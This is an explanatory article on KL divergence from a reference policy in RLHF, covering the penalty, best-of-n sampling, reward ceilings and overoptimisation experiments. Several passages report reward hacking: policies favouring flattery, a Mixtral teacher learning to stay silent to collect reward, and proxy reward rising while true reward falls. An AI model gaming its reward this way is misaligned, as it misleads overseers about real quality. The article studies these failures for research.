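# When a policy far from its reference still performs well: KL divergence and the safety of large distributional shift

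## What is KL divergence from a reference policy, and why is it kept small?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying things and collecting rewards, developers use it to track how much training has changed the system from its starting version. Most people who train chat models also try to keep it small, because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want. A system that has changed a great deal may have found ways of collecting reward that nobody intended.

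*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a penalty on KL divergence as the most popular way to control this kind of training, but Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists recent recipes for reasoning models and software agents that omit it. Some heavily changed systems also perform well by the standards people care about, so it remains unclear whether distance from the reference policy is harmful in itself or only under certain conditions.

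### Policies and rewards

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output or action. A language model is a policy that gives each response y to a prompt x a probability, written π(y|x). The reference policy, π0, is the policy training starts from, and distance is measured from it.

The running example is a chat model trained on human comparisons. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its text predictor GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting supervised model is the reference policy. Contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained another network to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement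 learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the supervised model so that its answers scored higher with that network. The PPO step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the network's scores were the only measure of quality during that step.

The scoring network is a reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the same method to train summarisers of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their reward model gives each summary a score. When a person prefers a summary with score a to one with score b, the training loss is −ln σ(a − b), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reducing this loss brings the gap between the scores closer to the log odds that a person prefers the first summary to the second, so a gap of 2 predicts odds of about seven to one.

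The true reward measures what people actually care about, such as accurate and helpful answers. The reward model is a proxy reward, an imperfect measure that training optimises. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines the error at each response as proxy reward minus true reward. Stiennon and colleagues found one such error in their reward model, which overrated length. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also made the summary shorter, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

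Human comparisons can themselves be a flawed measure of what researchers want. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the first paper to train language models this way, produced summarisers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, perhaps because copying is quick to check. Some later experiments avoid this problem by using a fixed reward model in place of people, so researchers can compute the true reward (called gold reward in those experiments). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) did this to study overoptimisation, in which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls.

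### The formula, per response and per token

For a given prompt, the KL divergence of a new policy π from the reference is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y|x) · ln [π(y|x) / π0(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all responses y. Put in words, it is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the log of how much more likely the new policy makes them than the reference does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. For a set of prompts one takes the average over them.

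Suppose a user asks the chat model whether a business plan is any good, and the model has only three possible answers.

| Answer | π0 | π | ln(π/π0) | π · ln(π/π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief verdict | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.916 | −0.183 |
| Careful critique | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.693 | −0.139 |
| Flattery | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.792 | 1.075 |

The last column adds up to 0.753 nats, nearly all of it from flattery, which the new policy makes six times as likely. The order of the two policies matters, and averaging over the reference's outputs instead gives 0.556. Reinforcement learning normally uses the first version because its samples come from the policy being trained. That version heavily penalizes producing outputs that the reference rarely produces, and only lightly penalizes no longer producing outputs that the reference did.

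A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. As Lambert explains, they draw responses from the current policy, compute the log-probability of each under both the policy and the reference, and average the difference.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logs turn the product into a sum, so the KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' contributions. An average of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats in one task and 10 in another, on continuations of 24 tokens, which is 0.25 and about 0.42 nats per token. At those targets, their policies diverged less per response than the 1,000-token policy, but more than ten times as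 much per token. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response, and how long the responses are.

### The KL penalty and its solution

A KL penalty puts the distance into the training objective. The policy maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π0),

where r is the proxy reward, E is the average over the policy's own responses, and the coefficient β sets the price of each nat. In practice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty falls on every token while the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response.

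This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β ln(π*/π0) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π*. Training therefore multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales, and Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference".

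Suppose the reward model in the example assigns a reward of 0 to the brief verdict, 1 to the critique and 2 to flattery. The best policy then depends on β as follows.

| β | Brief verdict | Careful critique | Flattery | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.95 |
| close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.30 |

If only the critique is of real value to the user, a mild tilt improves the policy but a strong one ruins it. The last row also shows the maximum KL divergence the tilt can reach. Moving all probability onto one answer gives a KL divergence equal to the log of one over that answer's reference probability, here ln 10. No amount of reward can make the policy choose an answer that has probability zero under the reference.

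Only the ratio r/β enters the solution, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward model's outputs. Ziegler and colleagues partly addressed this by rescaling their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference's outputs. Even so, runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL, which served as a budget limiting that distance. They adjusted β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. Lambert notes that developers have since gone back to a small fixed β when they use a penalty at all.

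The effect of the KL penalty also depends on how it is implemented. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the common ways of turning the penalty into a training signal. The correct signal pushes against a response in proportion to ln(π/π0). GRPO, an algorithm behind several well-known reasoning models, uses 1 − π0/π instead. The two nearly agree when the policies are close, but for a response that has become 100 times more likely than under the reference policy, the correct push is 4.6 and GRPO's is 0.99. GRPO's push can never exceed 1, so it gets weaker relative to the correct one as a response becomes more likely.

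### Best-of-n sampling

There is a way to move a policy without training it. In best-of-n sampling, one draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The procedure defines a new policy, and the usual formula for its KL divergence from the reference is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each possible response can be described by its reward quantile u under the reference, a number between 0 and 1. A single draw from the reference has a uniformly distributed u. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log ratio of new to old is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio under the new density. Since ln u averages −1/n there, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

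With n = 4 responses per prompt, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, and with n = 1,000 it gives about 5.9. The divergence grows very slowly with n, so reaching the 20 nats of the 1,000-token example would take more than a billion responses per prompt.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. For example, suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if the policy always gives the better output, its KL divergence from the model is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to turn up twice among the n samples, which is usually true of long free-form answers but often not of one-word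 answers.

### Why developers limit the distance

The main argument for keeping KL divergence small is that the reward model's scores may be valid only for outputs like those it was trained on. In InstructGPT, most of the ranked answers came from the supervised models and only some from policies already trained with PPO, so the reward model had learned to judge answers much like the reference's. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the KL penalty to keep the policy within the range where the scores are valid, because a policy very different from the reference produces outputs unlike the reward model's training data. Stiennon and colleagues give the same reason and add that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output.

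Such collapses are easy to produce. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty and rewarded positive sentiment, two continuations of one passage began with the same string of repeated words. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, a guide for users of a popular training library, warns of texts stuffed with exclamation marks or emojis, and of high-scoring output that isn't language.

Another reason to keep KL divergence small, according to Beirami and colleagues, is that a small value implies that the policy has largely kept the reference's capabilities. Developers also monitor KL divergence during training because it takes little compute and, as Lambert notes, a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

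*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a flawed proxy reward can do by limiting how far the policy can move, without correcting the reward. This seems right, so the case for a tight limit depends on how inaccurate the reward is away from the reference policy.

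### Three claims and a definition of "safe"

The common assumption that a policy should stay close to its reference runs together three claims, which can be true or false separately.

Keeping KL divergence small may not be enough for safety, though that is the hope behind using the penalty as a safeguard. Ziegler and colleagues reported an accident in which a coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so that training pursued the worst-rated text while still holding the model to natural language. The model soon wrote fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. *Catastrophic Goodhart* also proves that, for some kinds of reward error, KL regularisation does not prevent a policy from earning enormous proxy reward while being no more useful than the model it started from.

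A large KL divergence from the reference policy is a warning sign because broken runs often have one, but it does not prove that a run is broken.

The right KL limit depends on the task. Researchers who reuse a β or an alarm level from another project are assuming that one limit suits all tasks, though few would defend that assumption. Ziegler and colleagues varied their settings. Besides using separate targets of 6 and 10 nats, they set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

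Here, a policy is safe if its true reward is no lower than the reference's and training has not seriously damaged behaviour that the objective leaves out. InstructGPT shows why the second condition is needed. Labellers preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, yet Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They greatly reduced these drops by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text.

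The standard is relative, so a policy can meet it and still be dangerous if the reference was dangerous. How much damage counts as serious also depends on what people use the model for.

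## What does a large KL divergence tell us about a policy?

A policy with a large KL divergence from its reference may be much better than the reference, much worse, or different in ways that don't matter. A small divergence is more informative, because it limits how much the average reward can rise or fall. This means that keeping a policy close to its reference also rules out large improvements.

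### The ceiling on changes in reward

The limit depends on how widely rewards vary under the reference. The usual assumption is that they are sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that extreme rewards are at least as rare as they would be on a bell curve of some width σ. Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, give the exact condition. If μ is the average reward under the reference, then for every number λ

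E_π0[exp(λ(r − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2).

Very high or very low rewards make the left side grow quickly with λ, so the condition restricts both tails. For a normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation. For other distributions, σ is at least the standard deviation and can be much larger. Any reward confined to a fixed range satisfies the condition, with σ at most half the width of the range.

The derivation starts from the penalised objective, E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π0), whose largest possible value is β ln Z, reached by the reward-tilted reference. Dividing by β and writing f for r/β gives the entropy inequality:

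E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + ln E_π0[exp(f)].

It holds for any function f of the response, so one can choose f = λ(r − μ) with λ positive. The sub-Gaussian condition bounds the last term by λ²σ²/2. Dividing through by λ gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.

This is true for every positive λ, so the best bound comes from the λ that makes the right side smallest. That is λ = √(2·KL)/σ, at which the two terms are equal, and their sum is σ√(2·KL). Running the same steps with μ − r in place of r − μ gives the same limit on losses. Together,

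|E_π[r] − μ| ≤ σ√(2·KL).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the ceiling this way for language models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives it within a proof about how much preference data a given KL budget requires. For a reward between 0 and R, σ is at most R/2, so the ceiling becomes R√(KL/2), the form used in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025).

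Before the inequality was used on language models, Russo and Zou (2015) proved a version of it in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* to bound how much an analyst exaggerates by reporting the most striking of many results. If m results are bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, the largest averages at most σ√(2 ln m), and it approaches that value as m grows. Best-of-n sampling applies the same procedure to responses.

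When rewards under the reference are Gaussian, the tilted policy reaches the ceiling. Tilting by exp(λr) shifts the whole distribution up by λσ² and gives a KL of λ²σ²/2 nats. Mroueh concludes that no training algorithm can beat the ceiling, and that only a reference with fatter reward tails would raise it. For one class of fatter tails, the ceiling gains an extra term proportional to KL. This may matter in practice, because most reward models end in a layer with no upper limit on its output, and nothing in their design makes their scores sub-Gaussian.

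Turned around, the inequality gives a minimum distance for any improvement:

KL ≥ (improvement)² / (2σ²).

Improving the average reward by σ requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats, 2σ requires 2 nats, and 4σ requires 8 nats. Best-of-n sampling reaches 8 nats at about 8,100 responses per prompt, and if rewards are normally distributed, the best response averages about 3.8σ above the reference. A developer who limits KL to 2 nats therefore rules out every policy more than 2σ better than the reference, however accurate the reward. Arguments for staying close to the reference often omit this drawback.

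KL divergence limits how much a policy's average reward can change, but it doesn't guarantee any change. A policy 8 nats from its reference may have gained 4σ, lost 4σ or have the same average reward. Mroueh gives a guaranteed minimum gain only for best-of-n sampling from a reference whose rewards have an upper tail at least as heavy as a normal distribution's.

The ceiling applies separately to the proxy reward, the true reward and any other score computed from a response, each with its own σ. It also applies to averages over prompts. A policy that is 0.1 nats from the reference on average might be 10 nats away on 1% of prompts and identical to the reference on the rest. On that 1%, the reward could fall by as much as 4.5σ.

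### Three policies

Suppose a chat model is trained to open every response with a stock phrase that the reference uses to open one response in 10,000, and then continues exactly as the reference would after that phrase. Every response it gives is 10,000 times as likely as under the reference, so the KL divergence is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. If users do not care about the phrase, quality is unchanged. All of the divergence comes from the first few tokens, and over a 1,000-token response it averages less than 0.01 nats per token.

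The next policy answers a hard mathematics problem that the reference gets right once in 1,000 tries. It gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference does when it succeeds. Each of its answers is 1,000 times as likely as under the reference, so its KL divergence from the reference is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Its success rate is 100%, compared with 0.1% for the reference.

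No policy that always succeeds on this problem can be closer than that. In general, raising the probability of some kind of output from p to q costs at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A policy that solves the problem half the time must have a KL divergence of at least 2.8 nats from its reference, and a KL budget of 1 nat would limit the success rate to about 22%.

The last policy behaves like the reference except that 1% of its outputs are a single disastrous response that the reference gives with a probability of one in a million. By the same formula, its KL divergence is 0.01 × 9.21 − 0.01, or about 0.08 nats. The disastrous response has become 10,000 times as likely, the same factor as for the stock phrase, but the divergence is small because the log ratio of 9.2 applies to only one output in a hundred. A service that answered a million such requests a day would go from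 about one disastrous response a day to about 10,000.

Monitoring KL divergence would probably not catch this. Developers estimate it from samples, and a sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of not including the disaster. The estimate would then be −0.01 nats, which looks like no change. A KL budget would help only if it were extremely tight. To guarantee that the disaster stays rarer than one in 10,000, the budget for each response would have to be below 0.0004 nats, a tiny fraction of the targets that Ziegler and colleagues set.

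The ceiling holds for all three policies, but only with the right σ. Atouani and colleagues give the exact value for a pass/fail reward that the reference earns with probability p:

σ² = (1 − 2p) / (2 ln((1 − p)/p)).

For the mathematics problem, σ is 0.27 and the ceiling on the gain is 0.9991. A policy that solves the problem every time gains 0.999, almost all the improvement that a KL divergence of 6.9 nats allows. Replacing σ with the ordinary standard deviation, 0.032, would give a ceiling of 0.12, but the actual gain is more than eight times that.

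The same mistake is more dangerous with rare disasters. At 0.08 nats, the correct σ of 0.19 gives a ceiling of 7.7 percentage points on the rise in the disaster's probability, and the actual rise of one point is well below it. Using the standard deviation of 0.001 instead gives an apparent ceiling of only 0.04 points. A developer who measured the spread of rewards on a few thousand reference outputs would probably never see the disaster, and would conclude that 0.08 nats was harmless.

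### Irrelevant, beneficial and harmful shifts

KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, but not whether the change made it better or worse, because the formula does not include the reward. Suppose the reference also gives one particular wrong answer to the mathematics problem once in 1,000 tries. A policy that always gives this wrong answer has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference, the same as the policy that always succeeds.

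Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret the KL divergence in terms of an observer who watches the new policy act without knowing whether it is the new policy or the reference. The divergence is the amount of evidence the observer can expect to collect that it is the new one. A large divergence therefore means that the change is easy to detect from the policy's actions, but it doesn't show whether the change is good or bad.

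Grouping responses by their true reward makes the point exact. The total divergence then splits into two parts:

KL(π‖π0) = KL between the two policies' distributions of true reward + average KL among responses of equal true reward.

Only the first part can change the average true reward. It accounts for all 6.9 nats in the policy that always solves the problem. In the policy with the stock phrase it is zero, and all 9.2 nats come from shifting probability among equally good responses. If the reference's use of the phrase is independent of whether its answer is right, a policy that always solved the problem and always opened with the phrase would be 16.1 nats away. The total alone would not show that 9.2 of those nats had no effect on the average true reward.

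We can therefore sort shifts by how they affect the true reward and behaviour that the objective leaves out. A shift is irrelevant if it changes neither enough to matter, beneficial if it raises the true reward without serious damage to other behaviour, and harmful if it lowers the true reward or does such damage. Real training usually produces a mixture of these.

An irrelevant shift can produce a large KL divergence. If a user sets a language model to pick the likeliest token every time, the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt. Suppose that answer is 1,000 tokens long and each token had a probability of 0.8 under ordinary sampling. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling is then about 223 nats, yet few users would say they were talking to a different model. Whether a shift is irrelevant also depends on how the model is used. A stock opening phrase does no harm in conversation,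 but it breaks a program that expects the reply to be a bare number.

Gao and colleagues point out in their work on overoptimisation that some changes to a policy are unrelated to the reward, and that these raise KL divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold reward. They add that very small, well-aimed changes could substantially alter a policy's behaviour while keeping KL divergence small. This is why they advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimised. In their experiments, reinforcement learning reached similar rewards to best-of-n sampling at a much larger KL divergence.

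Cohen and colleagues produced a harmful shift at about the same KL divergence as the stock phrase. They had the language model Mixtral play a teacher in a written conversation, and rewarded it when the student's replies, which Mixtral also wrote, sounded positive. They limited the policy's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token transcript. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the policy learned to say nothing and collect a steady reward while both sides stayed silent. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's transcripts better than those of the 10-nat policies 84.7% of the time, and better than those of the 20-nat policies 88.7% of the time.

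Most of the KL divergence came at the start. Once a few exchanges had been silent, the original model also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the 10-nat policies stayed silent about as often and the 20-nat policies more often, although the divergence per token had fallen. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. This is clearly right for behaviour that a policy can switch into once and then continue with little added divergence.

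### The direction of the divergence

The names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" don't refer to the same order of the policies in every paper, so it is safer to write out the order. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), like much work on language models, uses "reverse KL" for the usual KL(π‖π0) and "forward KL" for KL(π0‖π). *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training several language models to work together, uses "forward" for the divergence from the new policy to the old one.

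The usual order, KL(π‖π0), penalises new outputs far more heavily than dropped ones. If the new policy ever produces something to which the reference gives probability zero, the log ratio for that output is infinite, and so is the whole divergence. An output that the new policy has stopped producing contributes nothing, so a policy can collapse onto a single kind of output without any infinite penalty, as *TMPO* (2026) explains term by term. The reverse order, KL(π0‖π), averages over the reference's outputs, so it penalises dropped outputs heavily and becomes infinite if the new policy drops any of them completely.

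| Policy | KL(π‖π0) | KL(π0‖π) | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens with the stock phrase | 9.2 | infinite | none |
| Gives only correct answers | 6.9 | infinite | success rises from 0.1% to 100% |
| Disastrous response in 1% of outputs | 0.08 | 0.01 | disaster 10,000 times as likely |

Swapping the order of the two policies does not make KL divergence a better measure of quality. The perfect solver is infinitely far from the reference because it never makes the reference's mistakes, and the disaster is even harder to detect than before. However, KL(π0‖π) does detect lost behaviour. If 5% of the reference's answers to a medical question include a warning about a drug interaction and the new policy never gives the warning, KL(π‖π0) may be only 0.05 nats, while KL(π0‖π) is infinite.

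Experimental results differ on which direction of KL divergence makes the better penalty. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that penalising KL(π0‖π) when training on checkable answers improved accuracy on a single try and over several tries. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the usual direction, KL(π‖π0), worked better for a small model learning mathematics, probably because the other direction kept the model's answers more varied than was useful. Both results could be correct, since preserving the reference's variety helps only when some of that variety is useful.

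An infinite KL(π‖π0) is rare for language models because they compute token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero. Pretraining also penalises them without limit for ruling out anything in the data, which leaves them with some probability on a very broad range of text, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Exact zeros appear mainly when a developer blocks certain tokens. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) objects to the usual KL penalty because it confines a policy to outputs the reference can produce. For language models, the penalty is better understood as discouraging unlikely outputs than as forbidding them, since the smallest KL divergence for a policy that always gives outputs of a kind with total reference probability p is ln(1/p) nats, which is finite whenever p is above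 zero.

If an outcome truly has zero probability under the reference, it also has zero probability under any policy with finite KL divergence from it. Cohen and colleagues value this guarantee. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of outputs, does not provide it. A policy within 0.01 of the reference in total variation distance can put up to 1% of its probability on outputs the reference never produces.

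However, the guarantee is only as good as the reference, and a language model imperfectly imitates the people who wrote its training data. Cohen and colleagues prove that two policies can each be very close to a third yet infinitely far from each other. Suppose a person never takes some action, and a model imitating them takes it one time in 1,000. A policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

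Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher is a milder case. If a behaviour appears in one conversation in 22,000, a policy that always shows it is 10 nats from the distribution of those conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. So the 10-nat policies were probably more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral had learned to imitate.

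## How does true reward change as a policy moves away from its reference?

In most experiments with learned rewards, true reward rises as a policy starts to move away from its reference, peaks, and then falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this pattern in detail, and their curves are the usual evidence for keeping KL divergence small. But the KL divergence at which true reward peaked varied widely with the optimisation method and the reward model, so their results support having some limit without establishing what it should be.

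### The gold reward experiments

Locating the peak takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

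The policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter model, first trained to imitate human-written answers. They moved it away from that starting point with either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model. In nearly all the reinforcement learning runs, they set the KL penalty to zero. They shifted the scores so that the reference averages 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 means one standard deviation better than the reference's average answer.

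One of their prompts asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, a single draw produced a rambling answer about mussels, with a gold score of −0.52. Of 10 draws, the one the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At 100 draws the top answer was about a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34 although the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90. At 30,000 draws the top answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts.

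### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d = √KL. For best-of-n sampling the curve that fitted was

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The logarithm is natural, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, α measures how fast reward rises at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty, which is also usually written β.

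Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They accept that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite, which would break the σ√(2·KL) ceiling on changes in reward. They tried versions with a finite slope, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

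Both peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β),

where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

where the gain is β · exp(α/β − 1). Here the gain disappears at e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the KL.

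The following values are invented, but they show how sensitive the peak is to β.

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.15 | 11.1 | 1.67 | 44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.30 | 106 | 3.09 | 786 |

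Cutting β by a quarter nearly doubles the KL at which true reward peaks for best-of-n and multiplies it by more than five for reinforcement learning. If a developer finds that 20 nats is the right limit for the reward model in the third row and uses it for the one in the fourth, training stops at a gain of 2.46, a fifth short of the best available. Using the fourth row's 106-nat limit for the third row's reward model is worse, because the gain falls to 0.69, compared with 1.79 at 20 nats. The safe distance therefore depends on both the reward model and the optimisation method.

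### What moves the peak

The choice of method matters most. Reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it also takes far more KL before it overoptimises. Best-of-n searches close to the reference, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher than best-of-n's. It therefore produced the better policy if training stopped in time, even though it moved much further from the reference.

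Larger reward models also move the peak outward. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all proxy sizes, while β fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. With α fixed, a smaller β makes the peak higher and further away. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with size, so they could predict the peak gold reward for each proxy.

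More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training for longer on the same comparisons did not fix this. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, with no change in gold reward, whereas a single pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655 and substantially better gold reward. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, but they found only weak evidence for this.

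A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. This is the only result that supports reusing one project's KL limit in another. It comes from a comparison of just two policy sizes and holds only for a fixed reward model and method.

Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several KL penalty strengths and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its reference, so the penalty did not move the peak. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL without changing gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO also has a built-in penalty on how far each update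 moves the policy from its recent version. This led to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the reference, for reasons they could not explain.

If the result is general, a KL penalty is useful only to the extent that someone already knows how far the policy should move from its reference. At the same distance, a policy trained with the penalty would be no safer than one trained without it.

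The gold reward model limits how far these findings extend. It shares its architecture with the proxies, and the errors of different reward models are correlated, so a proxy's scores may match the gold model's more closely than they would match human judgements. The experiments also do not model any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues doubted that their policies were capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they advised caution in applying the curves to systems that could do so.

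### Refreshing the reward model

Developers often collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and train a new reward model partway through. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate how much this should help. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each. If α and β are the same every time and distances simply add up, each stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The k stages together give

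R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refreshing therefore adds β · d · log k to the gold reward. The new curve peaks at d = k · exp(α/β − 1), which is k times the original distance and k² times the original KL, and the peak is k times as high. In the last row of the table, four stages would move the peak from 106 nats to about 1,700 and raise the gain from 3.1 to 12.4 standard deviations. Few prompts are likely to have answers that good. Gao and colleagues say that the formula can hold only up to some number of stages, since their curve must break down at short distances.

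In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a policy with 410 million parameters over four rounds, using a gold model with 7 billion. In each round they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. With refreshed reward models, it stayed positive even at high KL, for every way they tried of combining the preference data.

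In the first round, a policy could move far beyond the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues set as targets before its gold reward collapsed, though the figures are not directly comparable because the answers differ in length.

The details fit the formula less well. Most of the improvement had arrived by the third round. The best recipe pooled the preference data from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original reference each time, so distance did not accumulate across rounds as the formula assumes. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly. In one set of these runs, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. These runs had a fixed length instead of stopping at each round's peak, so they are not a clean test of the formula, but they do show that a new reward model may not restore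 a policy's performance once it has moved too far. Wolf and colleagues also found that some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every design they tried.

### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known of the methods that skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It uses the exact solution to the penalised objective, in which the reward of a response equals the penalty coefficient times ln(π/π0), plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. When this expression replaces the reward in the loss for training a reward model, that term cancels, so the policy can be trained on human comparisons as if it were the reward model.

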